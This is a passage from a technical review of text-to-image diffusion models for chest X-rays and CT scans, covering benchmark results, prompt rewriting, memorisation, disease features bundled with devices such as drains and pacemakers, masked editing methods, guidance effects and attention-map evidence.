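| PixArt-Σ | 60.2 | 0.697 | 0.711 |
| Sana | 54.2 | 0.695 | 0.730 |
| RadEdit | 69.7 | 0.677 | 0.709 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 125.2 | 0.357 | 0.684 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 118.9 | 0.326 | 0.703 |
| LLM-CXR | 71.2 | 0.319 | 0.676 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 194.7 | 0.311 | 0.654 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 186.5 | 0.197 | 0.644 |
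| Lumina 2.0 | 101.2 | 0.121 | 0.533 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 91.3 | 0.044 | 0.544 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 122.4 | 0.036 | 0.456 |

Generated images can be realistic without matching their prompts. RadEdit and LLM-CXR have almost the same FID, but RadEdit's alignment is twice as high. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium makes more realistic images than version 1.4, but its images are almost unrelated to their prompts.

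The three models with the lowest alignment work almost like a control group. Dutt and colleagues trained only small added components of these large models, and suspect that this was too little for the models to learn radiology. The models' images were no less realistic than those of the older Stable Diffusion versions, but classifiers trained on them scored little better than chance or below it. A classifier can't learn a disease from images that don't match their labels. A classifier trained only on Sana's images scored 0.730 on real scans, compared with 0.731 for one trained on real scans. Sana's images must therefore contain a lot of what its prompts ask for.

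Across the eleven models, the usefulness of the images correlates at 0.84 with alignment and only −0.22 with FID. This difference comes entirely from three of the models. Among the other eight, FID and alignment predict usefulness equally well.

Performance also varied by condition. Sana's FID was 44.6 for healthy chests but 199.5 for a mixed category of rarer problems in the lining of the lungs. Dutt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.947 between how common a condition is in the training data and how well the models reproduce it. Part of this may come from the measure, since FID tends to be higher when computed from fewer images, and there are fewer images of rare conditions. The models differed less in usefulness when the researchers added synthetic images to real training scans, and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 helped as much as Sana's.

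### Meaning or wording

A model that follows the meaning of a prompt should generate much the same scan from a rephrased version. Cai and colleagues tested rephrasing on a large scale, though their aim was to improve the images. They left the Sana model from CheXGenBench unchanged and had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrite every prompt. FID fell from 54.2 to 27.6, but alignment with the original prompt also fell, from 0.695 to 0.609.

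They then trained the rewriter by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the rewriter produced five versions, and Sana generated images from these and the original, all from the same starting noise. The rewriter learned to prefer versions whose images scored better than the original's. This lowered FID slightly further, to 26.8, and brought alignment back to 0.696. The recovery in alignment isn't surprising, because the alignment score made up 45% of the training reward. As a more independent check, a classifier trained on the new images scored 0.746, compared with 0.730 for one trained on images from the original prompts.

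The rewriter mostly removed details that a single X-ray can't show. Prompts shrank from about 60 tokens to 36. The share of prompts that mentioned a comparison with an earlier scan fell from 51% to 13%, and the share that expressed uncertainty fell from 27% to 2%. So words such as "unchanged" and "likely" probably affect the image, even though they describe nothing visible in it.

However, the size of the effect is uncertain. When Cai and colleagues calculated FID separately for 14 conditions, rewriting improved five scores and worsened nine, and none changed by more than about 5%. The overall FID halved, which is odd when the scores for individual conditions hardly moved. Errors for different conditions might cancel out in the overall score. The two overall scores may also have been calculated differently, since one of them, 54.2, matches CheXGenBench's published figure to three decimal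 places.

Cai and colleagues also checked which details survived the rewriting. Words for left and right survived in 90% of cases, and findings ruled out in the original prompt did not become positive in 98% of cases. But only 60% of positive findings survived. The check is strict about wording and probably missed some synonyms. Even so, if rewriting loses a substantial share of findings while average alignment stays the same, alignment is a poor test of whether an image shows each finding. These figures describe the rewritten prompts, so they don't show how often Sana puts a finding on the correct side of the image. In one of the paper's examples, Sana drew an effusion mainly on the wrong side until the rewriter changed the prompt.

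#### Prompts that act as retrieval keys

A prompt can also control an image because the model has memorised a training scan. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, looked for this in RadEdit with a score based on the two predictions used in classifier-free guidance:

$$d_{\text{mem}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\varepsilon_{\text{cond}}-\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}}\rVert_2$$

This is the average size of the difference the prompt makes over $T$ denoising steps. Different starting noise gives different images with an ordinary prompt, but a memorised prompt overrides the noise and the images look nearly identical. A very strong text effect can therefore be a sign of either copying or understanding.

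Dutt calculated the score for every distinct prompt in MIMIC-CXR and examined the top 1%. In these prompts, the token with the largest effect was the row of underscores that the dataset's curators used to replace names, dates and other private details. It appears in 21,373 distinct prompts and has no medical meaning that could explain its effect.

When Dutt replaced the marker with random words or numbers, or deleted it, the images still looked alike, so the marker isn't the whole explanation. The average distance between 50 images from the same prompt rose only from 0.38 to between 0.42 and 0.45. The rest of the phrase was apparently enough to retrieve the same picture. Dutt compared the generated images with each other, not with training scans. Dutt also reports no distance for ordinary prompts, so it is hard to judge how extreme these values are.

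CheXGenBench provides more direct evidence of copying. Dutt and colleagues generated ten images for each of 2,000 training prompts and used a network that recognises whether two X-rays come from the same patient. Depending on the generator, between 10% and 25% of the prompts gave at least one image that the network confidently matched to the original patient.

Memorisation complicates the tests of prompt control too. Many radiology impressions are stock phrases. In one filtered set of 110,000 MIMIC-CXR samples, 2,337 had the identical text "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality." A prompt from a patient outside the training set can therefore still match text that appeared thousands of times in training.

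#### Prompts that contradict the training data

Unusual combinations are a better test, because the model can't rely on what normally goes together. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik et al., 2025) studies them in generators of everyday images. For example, the prompt "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower, and a prompt for a woman writing with a dart produces a woman writing with a pen. These prompts fail because the model associates butterflies with flowers and writing with pens, even though neither prompt contradicts itself.

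Huberman and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, score each image from 20 to 100 on how well it matched its prompt. The generator FLUX averaged 93 on simple prompts, 79 on 500 strange ones, and 44 on the 100 hardest of these. They chose those 100 because current models struggle with them, so 44 is close to a worst case.

They then changed the prompt during denoising. The early steps fix the layout and the later ones add detail, so the first prompt might describe a dog and a bird at midday, and a later one might replace them with a howling wolf and a bat. Without this switch, the model drew the wolf at night with a moon. FLUX's score on the hardest set rose to 62 with no further training. The model could draw many of these scenes, but the usual associations interfered when it received the whole prompt at once.

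A comparable prompt for an X-ray generator would describe a large pneumothorax in a patient with no chest drain, or severe edema in a standing PA view. The results for everyday images show why good scores on ordinary impressions are not enough, since nearly all of those impressions describe combinations that are common in the training data. These results don't prove that X-ray generators would fail.

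### Text-to-CT

The evidence on how generators of three-dimensional CT scans respond to prompts is less systematic. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying Promises, Risks, & Challenges* (Morrison, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), four radiologists, three trainees and two medical students wrote prompts for MedSyn, which generates lung CT scans. Each participant made two to four scans during an interview. The aim was to learn how such a tool might be useful, and the study did not measure how often prompts worked.

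The model responded to many of the requests, including some for conditions that its developers had not tested. One trainee asked for a small effusion and got one so small that the trainee reconsidered the description of a real patient's scan. Another trainee had trouble making a condition less severe. Requests for contrast-enhanced CT scans, in which an injected fluid makes some structures stand out, failed because the training data contained none.

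Participants also found abnormalities they had not asked for and missed some of those they had requested. A radiologist who requested a severe lung infection also noticed signs of cancer in the bones. Less experienced users were often unsure whether the requested condition was there at all, and a student who had asked for a tear in the aorta wondered whether they saw it only because they expected to. Someone who knows the prompt may therefore judge too generously whether the image matches it.

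### What dependence on the text leaves open

Together, the radiologists' ratings and the results from classifiers trained on synthetic images are strong evidence that current generators use their prompts, but they show much less about which parts of the image carry the prompt's information.

Two hypothetical generators each receive 100 prompts for a pneumothorax and 100 for a healthy chest. Generator A draws a collapsed lung for every pneumothorax prompt and adds a drain to 40 of those images. Generator B draws a drain for every pneumothorax prompt but never a collapsed lung. With either generator, a viewer could tell from the image which kind of prompt produced it, so both depend completely on the text.

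A classifier that relies on drains would give B a high score. If many of the real patients in the test set also had drains, a new classifier trained on B's images would do well on them too. Ji and colleagues reduce this risk a little by testing on a separate dataset, where adding ChexGen's images to the real training scans raised the average AUC-ROC from 70.8% to 73.4%. But drains accompany pneumothorax in many hospitals, so changing the dataset doesn't eliminate the risk.

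Review by radiologists is the best way to detect generator B, because they would notice that the lung had not collapsed. Their mostly positive ratings of RoentGen and ChexGen make it unlikely that these models usually replace the requested finding with something else. However, an average rating for the whole image would not show whether generator A adds drains too often, or whether it can leave them out on request. *RoentMod* uses RoentGen's weights to edit existing scans, and its test is more suitable because it scores separately whether the requested finding appears and whether unrelated conditions appear with it.

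## The view that a finding is learned together with the features that accompany it

The third view is that generators behave much like generator A in the example above. They learn what a collapsed lung looks like, but they also learn the drains, pacemakers and view positions that usually accompany a finding, so naming a finding in the prompt also produces the features that come with it.

The case for this view starts from the training objective, which fits the model to $p(\text{image}\mid\text{text})$, the distribution of scans that accompany a given report. If the word "pneumothorax" predicts both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, this objective trains the model to generate both and doesn't distinguish between them. The model can learn which of the two the word refers to only from scans that show one without the other.

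This view fits both the evidence that prompts steer images and the sceptics' worry about confounders. It adds the prediction that changing only the name of the disease in a prompt should also change the features that accompany the disease. Researchers can check this by editing real scans. They run the denoising process backwards to turn a scan into noise, a step called inversion, and then denoise it again with a different prompt. Ideally, this changes only the part of the scan that the new words describe.

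### A pacemaker that disappears with the enlarged heart

A striking example comes from *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 170,333 MIMIC-CXR images and kept the text encoder frozen. They built the captions from a template instead of using radiologists' impressions. Each caption gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by whichever of 14 labels applied. One label, "support devices", covered pacemakers, tubes and wires, and the captions had no separate term for a pacemaker.

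In one experiment, researchers took scans showing an enlarged heart and several devices, and changed the prompt from a chest X-ray "with cardiomegaly and support devices" to one "with no cardiomegaly". The edit removed the cardiomegaly and the pacemaker but left the other devices in place. The model can't have learned to link the two directly from the captions, which never distinguish a pacemaker from a chest tube. It probably learned the link from images captioned "cardiomegaly", in which the device tends to be a pacemaker.

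Kumar and colleagues show this in example images and don't report how often it happens. Their edited prompt also dropped the words "and support devices", so it changed two things at once. The missing words wouldn't explain why only the pacemaker disappeared, but its position might, because a pacemaker's wires run to the heart, which the edit has to redraw. The paper's numerical scores don't settle the question, because they measure whether the intended attribute changed and how similar the whole image stayed, and a missing pacemaker would barely affect either.

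The same model also changed a pleural effusion when the prompt changed only the patient's age. The researchers viewed this change more favorably because their baseline causal model includes an effect of age on effusion. The generator contains no such assumption and presumably handles both cases the same way, by changing whatever tended to vary with the word in its training data.

### Drains that disappear with the pneumothorax

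*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with chest drains. RadEdit is the name of their editing method, but later work also uses it for the underlying generator, which CheXGenBench tested. They trained this generator on 487,680 X-rays from three public datasets, with a frozen text encoder. The prompts were impressions for MIMIC-CXR scans and lists of labels for the other two datasets. ChestX-ray8, one of those two, has no label for devices, so its prompts never mention a drain, even when one is obvious in the image.

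The preprint *RadEdit* (2023) first tried an existing editing method, LANCE, which relies on the prompt alone and works well on everyday photographs. Given a scan with a pneumothorax and a drain, and the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal chest, LANCE removed the pneumothorax but also removed the drain. In a supplement, *RadEdit* argues that the generator had learned a correlation between diseases and support devices.

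That reading is plausible, but the prompt weakens the evidence for it. The prompt describes a normal chest, which rarely has a drain, so it may partly explain why the model removed both. In another example in the supplement, with the narrower prompt "No pneumothorax", LANCE kept most of the drain and failed to remove the pneumothorax properly, which is nearly the opposite result.

Features may also disappear because the scans are unfamiliar to the generator. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE to remove signs of COVID-19 from scans in a collection called BIMCV, the laterality markers disappeared as well. The generator can't have learned to associate those markers with COVID-19, because its three training datasets all predate the pandemic and none includes BIMCV scans. The researchers suggest in their supplement that editing makes unfamiliar scans look more like the training data.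 The pneumothorax scans came from CANDID-PTX, a dataset also new to the generator, so some drains may have disappeared for the same reason.

A test of another editing method, DiffEdit, controls the wording better. DiffEdit compares the model's behaviour under the old and new prompts to predict which region the edit should affect, then changes only that region. The researchers split each prompt into a part about the pneumothorax and a part about the drain, then replaced the first part with "No pneumothorax" and left the second unchanged. The predicted region, or mask, should therefore have covered only the pneumothorax.

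The Dice score measures how closely these masks match hand-drawn outlines. It is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. If each mask covers 1,000 pixels and they share 184, the score is 18.4%. DiffEdit got this score with settings tuned on a separate set of images. Tuning the settings for each image separately, which requires knowing the correct outline in advance, raised the score only to 33.8%.

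A low Dice score doesn't by itself show that the masks followed the drains, since a mask that misses half the pneumothorax also scores badly. The evidence for that comes from the example masks, which often include the drain as well as the pneumothorax or instead of it. Measuring the share of each mask that fell on the drain would have been more informative. Even so, this is better evidence that a finding is learned together with its accompanying features than the missing drain in LANCE, because the words about the drain stayed the same.

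### Edit masks and keep masks

RadEdit's solution is to have a person specify what should change and what should stay. It uses two masks, which are maps with a 1 for every position inside a region and a 0 everywhere else. To remove a pneumothorax but leave the drain, the "edit" mask covers the pneumothorax and the "keep" mask covers the drain. The method then works as follows:

1. It inverts the original scan, storing a noisy version of the scan for every step, $\hat{x}_t$, and the random noise needed to get from one step to the next.
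2. Starting from the noisiest version, it predicts the noise with the prompt and without it, and combines the two predictions by classifier-free guidance with a weight of 15.
3. It uses the guided prediction only inside the edit mask, and the unprompted prediction everywhere else:

$$\varepsilon_t=m_{\text{edit}}\odot\varepsilon_{\text{guided}}+(1-m_{\text{edit}})\odot\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}}$$

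4. It removes some of the predicted noise and adds the stored noise to get the next image, $x_{t-1}$.
5. Inside the keep mask, it discards the result and puts back the stored version of the original scan:

$$x_{t-1}\leftarrow m_{\text{keep}}\odot\hat{x}_{t-1}+(1-m_{\text{keep}})\odot x_{t-1}$$

6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.

$m_{\text{edit}}$ and $m_{\text{keep}}$ are the two masks, and $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. The keep mask takes precedence where the masks overlap because step 5 comes last. Positions outside both masks can still change, but the prompt doesn't influence them. This lets the model smooth the boundary between old and new content. DiffEdit doesn't allow such changes, and when it added a consolidation beside the heart, it left a visible gap between the consolidation and the heart.

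The masks also protect the patient's anatomy. In one test, Pérez-García and colleagues added edema to healthy scans, then checked whether a program that outlines lungs still found the lungs in their original place. The program's Dice score was 95.5% on the original scans, 93.9% after RadEdit's edits and 80.1% after LANCE's, when both editors used the same inversion method. RadEdit's score fell to 86.2% with an older version of the inversion.

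In CANDID-PTX, only about 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set has 16 such images. RadEdit generated about 630 and used them to stress-test disease classifiers.

The generator still associates pneumothorax with drains, and the keep mask only prevents that association from affecting one part of one image. Someone has to anticipate the problem and outline the drain beforehand, so the method can't protect a feature that nobody thought of. It also assumes that the disease and the accompanying feature mostly occupy different places, but a drain often runs through the pocket of air that the edit should remove. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out unwanted changes, and that a flat X-ray may superimpose structures that no mask can separate.

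Masks are even less useful for features that affect the whole image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, point out that no mask can contain a change of view position or age. An edit meant to change something else can also alter such features. In an example from *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), four existing methods added edema to the same scan. According to demographic predictions for the edited images, three of the methods changed the patient's apparent race and the fourth changed the apparent age. The paper's remedy is again to confine edits to chosen regions.

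More recent editors can learn the mask instead of relying on a hand-drawn one. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) tested one on 2,400 requests, and 93.5% of its outputs made the requested change and passed checks on preservation and quality. However, a control version that protected the area outside the mask only at the final step, when the software combines the edited image with the original, did just 1.7 percentage points worse. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from copying the original scan rather than from controlling the model during generation.

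### Edits that separate disease from devices

In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) report edits that remove a disease from an image but keep the devices, without using a mask. No model could do this if bundling were unavoidable. The study has the same two lead researchers as the pacemaker study and uses the same base model, also with a frozen text encoder. The training images came from CheXpert, a public set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, and the captions listed each scan's labels, including one for support devices.

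In the examples, removing a pleural effusion leaves the pacemaker, and removing the devices leaves the disease. In one pair of images, a severe cardiomegaly disappears while the devices apparently remain, which is hard to reconcile with the disappearing pacemaker. Either the two models learned different things from different datasets, or each paper shows one of several outcomes that both models can produce, and selected examples can't show which explanation is correct.

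The numbers in *PRISM* don't measure separation either. When asked to remove devices, the model changed a classifier's output by 0.845 on average, compared with 0.781 for an older method, but the two figures come from different classifiers and neither measures whether the disease stayed the same. Adding the edited images to a classifier's training set raised its accuracy on pleural effusion from 0.80 to 0.88, and on three other labels by 0.01 to 0.03. That suggests the edited images contain useful information about disease, but the test set came from the same source as the training data, so a classifier that relied partly on devices could also have improved.

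The captions may explain part of the model's success. When every caption says whether devices are present, the training data contain many scans labelled with an effusion and no devices, and the model can learn what those look like. Impressions give a generator this information much less reliably. However, the pacemaker study suggests that mentioning devices is not always enough. Its captions used only a general term for them, and the bundling occurred among the features that term covered.

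### Whether reproducing a correlation is an error

A generator that draws drains as often as they occur in its training data is doing what it was trained to do. Whether this counts as a mistake depends partly on why the drain and the disease occur together. We can't determine the reason from statistics alone, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Very different causes can produce the same correlation, and the cause affects what should happen when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

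The standard example of a confounder in this literature is the drain that a doctor inserts to treat a pneumothorax. Both the pneumothorax and the drain then appear in the image, so the drain is a mediator, meaning a step on the path from a cause to its effect. *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele* (Ikram, 2019) defines a confounder in the strict sense as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. Here the exposure is the finding and the outcome is the image, and the drain doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't cause the pneumothorax it treats.

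Illness severity does fit the strict definition of a confounder. Severe heart failure can cause edema and can also keep a patient in bed, so that the scan has to be an AP view. Severity then affects the image by two routes, the edema and the view. Giving the same patient less edema would not turn the AP view into a PA one. Comparing only scans with the same view blocks the route through the view, even though the view isn't itself the common cause.

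The link between hospital and diagnosis often comes from how researchers assembled the dataset. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 scans, 100 of them with COVID-19. A researcher takes the 100 positive scans from the first hospital and the 900 negative scans from the second. The disease was equally common at both, but in the new dataset the first hospital's markers identify every case. This is a selection effect, because a scan's inclusion depends on both its hospital and its diagnosis, which makes the two related in the dataset. A hospital can also be a true common cause of the diagnosis and the marker, if it treats sicker patients and uses its own style of marker.

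Real examples can combine several of these. Kumar and colleagues note that an enlarged heart can lead to a pacemaker, and that pacemakers can also contribute to enlargement. An underlying heart condition could also cause both. A generator trained on scans and captions cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all of them can produce the same scan-caption pairs.

What the generator should do then depends on its purpose. A developer who wants synthetic scans that resemble one hospital's patients should want drains to appear as often as they do there, while one training a classifier to catch untreated pneumothorax needs many scans without drains. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that a classifier did far worse on pneumothorax cases without drains. It is hard to think of any purpose for which generated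 COVID-19 scans should carry one hospital's markers. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) argues that every method for measuring or reducing bias has to assume which causal routes are acceptable. A score for "confounding" in generated images therefore depends on a judgement about which routes are acceptable, and that judgement can't be made from the images alone.

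Even the share of pneumothorax scans that show a chest drain varies a lot between datasets. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) examined X-rays of patients lying on their backs at one German hospital. Drains appeared in 507 of 677 scans with a pneumothorax on one side (74.9%) and in 12.7% of scans without a pneumothorax. In another team's bedside X-rays, about half of the scans with a pneumothorax showed drains (*Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*). Doctors can also treat a pneumothorax by observation or surgery, so a generator that learns how often drains appear is partly learning local medical practice.

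In the data from Rueckel and colleagues, the share of pneumothoraces with a chest drain barely depends on size. It was 75% for those under 1 cm, 78% for those between 1 and 2 cm, and 72% for the largest. Drains may not be more common with larger ones because a working drain shrinks the pneumothorax, so many of the small ones may be large ones that doctors have already treated. If so, the pneumothorax affects whether a drain is present, and the drain also affects how the pneumothorax looks.

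### Holding the other features fixed

For a counterfactual edit, the wanted quantity is the effect of the finding with the co-occurring features held fixed. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, call the corresponding quantity in epidemiology a controlled direct effect. Adapted to X-rays, it is

$$\text{CDE}(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[X_{f=1,\,c}-X_{f=0,\,c}\right]$$

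where $X$ is some measurement of the image, such as the area of visible air, $f$ is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, and $c$ is a fixed setting of the other features, such as "drain in place, AP view". The subscripts mean that someone has set these values, as in an experiment, instead of merely finding scans that happen to have them.

This is more specific than the distinction between association and intervention. An association is the difference between scans with and without a pneumothorax, so it includes differences in drains, views and hospitals. An intervention would give a pneumothorax to otherwise identical patients. That would remove the differences due to severity and hospital, but many patients would later get a drain because of the pneumothorax. The total effect of the disease therefore includes drains, and only the controlled direct effect leaves them out.

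Typing a new prompt changes the model's input, but the resulting image doesn't necessarily show the effect of an intervention on the patient, because the model still generates from what it learned about scans whose reports contain those words. Xing and colleagues therefore describe prompts and masks as associative control, and replace the text with separate inputs for attributes such as view position and effusion.

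There are two complications. First, the effect can differ between settings of $c$. A lung that has partly re-expanded around a drain doesn't look like an untreated one, so an edit that works with a drain in place may fail without one. Second, the data must contain every relevant combination, a requirement that epidemiologists call positivity. The German scans satisfy it fairly well, with 170 cases of one-sided pneumothorax without a tube and 293 scans with a tube but no pneumothorax. CANDID-PTX comes close to violating it because a drain without a pneumothorax is so rare there. A generator trained on such data would have to extrapolate to the missing combination, and the loss would hardly penalise errors there.

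### How many drains a perfect model would draw

If, for example, 60 of 100 real images of pneumothorax show a drain, a model that copies the data faithfully should draw a drain in 60% of its images for the prompt "pneumothorax", provided that its training prompts never mention drains. A higher rate would mean that the model exaggerates the association.

The correct share of generated images with a drain changes if some reports mention the drain. Suppose reports mention it in 30 of the 60 cases that have one. The other 70 reports say only "pneumothorax", and 30 of their images contain a drain, so a perfect model would now draw one 43% of the time for that prompt. Leaving the drain out of a prompt thus becomes weak evidence that there isn't one. A user who wants no drain has to say so, and the model can follow that instruction only if enough training reports state that a drain is absent.

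Guidance can push the share further from the real one. Its aim, as *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) describes it, is to draw images from a reweighted distribution:

$$p_w(\text{image})\propto p(\text{image})\;p(\text{text}\mid\text{image})^{w}$$

The last factor is the probability the model implicitly assigns to the prompt given an image, and $w$ is the guidance weight. Raising $w$ favours images for which the prompt is most probable.

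Return to the 100 images and the one-word prompt, with no mention of drains anywhere in the training text. If the probability of the label "pneumothorax" depends on the finding alone, every one of the 100 images gets the same weight, and the share with drains stays at 60% for any $w$. Now suppose that the model gives the label a probability of 0.95 when there is a drain and 0.70 when there isn't. The odds of a drain become

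$$\frac{60}{40}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{w}$$

so each increase of 1 in the guidance weight multiplies the odds by about 1.36.

| Guidance weight | Share with a drain if the label depends on the finding alone | Share with a drain if the label is more probable with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the 100 images unweighted) | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | 73% |
| 4 | 60% | 84% |
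| 15 | 60% | 99% |

The 67% at a weight of 1 may not be an error in the model. If radiologists report 95% of the cases with a drain and only 70% of those without, then 67% of the scans labelled "pneumothorax" contain a drain, and the model has reproduced the labelled data correctly. At a weight of 4, which RoentGen and several other generators use, the share rises to 84%, higher than in any set of patients in the example. The higher weight has turned a modest association in the data into a strong one in the images, without any further training.

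Nearly every image would have a drain at RadEdit's weight of 15. Pérez-García and colleagues chose such a high weight so that edits would remove diseases completely, and this example shows why it helps to apply that weight only inside the edit mask.

In practice, guidance only approximates this weighting. The formula describes finished images, but the sampler works on noisy ones. At each step it combines the noisy versions of two distributions, which differs from adding noise to the combined distribution. *What does guidance do?* (2024) studies how far the resulting images depart from the formula.

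The departure could matter for drains. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, gave an everyday image generator prompts whose results split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated images from the same 512 noise patterns at each guidance weight. As the weight rose, more of the images showed one version, although some still showed the other even at high weights. Their mathematical model predicts a drift towards whatever the sampler would generate if it started from no noise.

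So the constant 60% in the table isn't guaranteed in practice, even for a model that has learned that the label depends on the finding alone. If a generator draws too many drains at a guidance weight of 4, guidance may have amplified a learned association, or the sampler may have drifted towards one typical image. Counting drains at a weight of 1 avoids both effects, because the sampler then uses the prompted prediction unchanged. If drains are already much more common at that weight than in real scans with the same prompt, the excess comes from the model itself. Neither the editing experiments with LANCE and DiffEdit nor those on pacemakers include such a count.

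## Whether attention maps and probes show what the model uses

Counting drains would test a generator's images. The sceptical view depends on attention maps and probes, which examine the generator's internal calculations. Such evidence can establish that information is present in some part of a model, or that the model uses it. Information is present if an observer can recover it from the numbers there, and the model uses it if changing it there changes the image. A generator could hold the position of a pneumothorax in numbers that barely affect the image, or draw the pneumothorax correctly from numbers that nobody has examined.

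### The end-of-string token

In the trainable-encoder model of Dombrowski and colleagues, the attention maps for disease words had an average contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) of only 0.13. But the map for the end-of-string token had a CNR of 0.68, close to its 0.72 in the frozen-encoder model.

This is possible because the text encoder processes text from left to right, so the end-of-string token and the padding after it can contain information from the whole phrase.

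When the encoder is trainable, it is trained together with the denoising network, and the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the noise. The loss is equally low whether the information needed to draw air beside the left lung is in the vector for "pneumothorax" or the vector for the end-of-string token, so training can move that information away from the word. Freezing the encoder prevents this because the denoising network can use only what each vector already contains.

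The scores for atelectasis fit this explanation. In the untuned model, the word "atelectasis" scored 0.25 and the end-of-string token 0.37. Fine-tuning with a trainable encoder lowered the word's score to −0.23 and raised the token's to 0.80. The token's score also rose for the other four findings for which Dombrowski and colleagues list it both before and after fine-tuning, for example from 0.45 to 0.89 on pneumonia. Their comparison lists only the three best words for each finding and has no end-of-string score for pneumothorax.

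Such a move can look like a complete failure, because the weights at each image position add up to one and one token's gain is another's loss. Suppose the weights in a simplified prompt are as follows:

| Token | Inside the radiologist's box | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Disease word | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| End-of-string token | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The disease word's map is darker inside the box than outside, so its CNR is negative. Yet the two tokens that carry the phrase have a combined weight of 0.70 inside the box and 0.50 outside. Attention weights also leave out the value vectors, which the network multiplies by those weights. A token with a small weight can therefore change the image more than one with a large weight if its value vector is long enough.

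The claim of "no semantic understanding" therefore goes beyond the evidence. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the trainable model lost most of the link between individual disease words and places in the scan. It kept a link between whole phrases and places, and that link became stronger for several findings. They reject the end-of-string token as a way of locating diseases because one phrase can describe several regions. That is a good reason not to use it for this purpose, but the token still links the phrase to places in the scan.

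The token's score doesn't prove understanding either, because a map that highlights the lungs or follows a drain can also score well. The word-by-word scores weaken the trainable model's one apparent success. Its map for pneumothorax had a CNR of 0.97, but its map for "small" scored 0.95 on the same finding. In "small left pneumothorax", the encoder's vector for "small" contains nothing about the disease, so the map may only reflect where pneumothoraces usually are. Alternatively, the end-of-string token may have marked the region in an earlier layer of the denoising network, and attention for the other words may have followed that mark. In that case, no word's map shows that word's own contribution.

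### Frozen encoders with weak disease words

Disease words can also have poor attention maps when the encoder is frozen. In *Zero-Shot Medical Phrase Grounding with Off-the-shelf Diffusion Models*, Vilouras, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested a publicly available chest X-ray generator without training it further. They gradually turned each real scan into noise using an empty prompt. At each step they also ran the model with the radiologist's phrase, but only to record the attention.

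On the 694 phrases that contain the disease's name, the maps of the name's tokens had an average CNR of 0.31. Averaging the maps of all tokens except padding raised this to 0.76. For pneumonia, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.93. The researchers attribute the gap to words for location and severity, such as "right" and "mild", but the average also included the end-of-string token. Either way, most of the useful information was outside the disease's name, in a model whose encoder had never changed.

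In the same study, the choice of CNR formula greatly changed the result for pneumothorax. The CNR was −0.08 with the minus sign kept and 0.46 with absolute values, although the same maps had an AUC-ROC of 49.5%, no better than chance. The average over all eight findings rose only from 0.84 to 0.92.

### Better maps from a radiology encoder

In *Generate to Ground*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) asked whether a better text encoder would improve the maps. Two of the three had worked on the original sceptical study. The team trained the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 162,651 image-text pairs from MIMIC-CXR, once with its general-purpose encoder, CLIP, and once with CXR-BERT, keeping both encoders frozen. Other researchers had trained CXR-BERT, a language model, on radiology reports, partly by matching words to regions of X-rays.

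Nützel and colleagues also measured overlap. They turned each map into a solid region, then divided the area it shared with the radiologist's box by the total area the two covered.

| | Frozen CLIP | Frozen CXR-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average CNR (absolute) | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Average overlap | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| CNR for pneumothorax (absolute) | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Overlap for pneumothorax | 0.31 | 0.34 |

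The improvement is large for most findings. For example, the CNR for cardiomegaly rose from 0.75 to 1.37. But pneumothorax stayed poor at 0.45, and because these are absolute values, that score may mean very little. Vilouras and colleagues got almost the same score, 0.46, from maps that were no better than chance. Nützel and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not learn pneumothorax properly, and suggest that its position and size may vary too much or that the reports may be too short.

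The CXR-BERT model had the best maps but produced the least realistic images of the three models, as measured by the version of Fréchet inception distance (FID) that uses X-ray features. It scored 18.0, worse than 14.5 for frozen CLIP and 7.7 for the trainable encoder of Dombrowski and colleagues. Nützel and colleagues argue that nobody can trust the images of a model with poor maps, because its internal representations can't be interpreted. Their argument depends on the maps showing how the model generates an image, and two of their own results cast doubt on this.

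### Maps without a word or without a patient

The start token marks the beginning of the prompt and has no meaning of its own, but in an example from Nützel and colleagues, its attention map still locates the disease well. They describe this map as the model's "image bias", meaning what the model highlights regardless of the words. If they are right, a good map for "consolidation" doesn't show that the word is guiding the model, because the model could highlight the same abnormal-looking area for any word.

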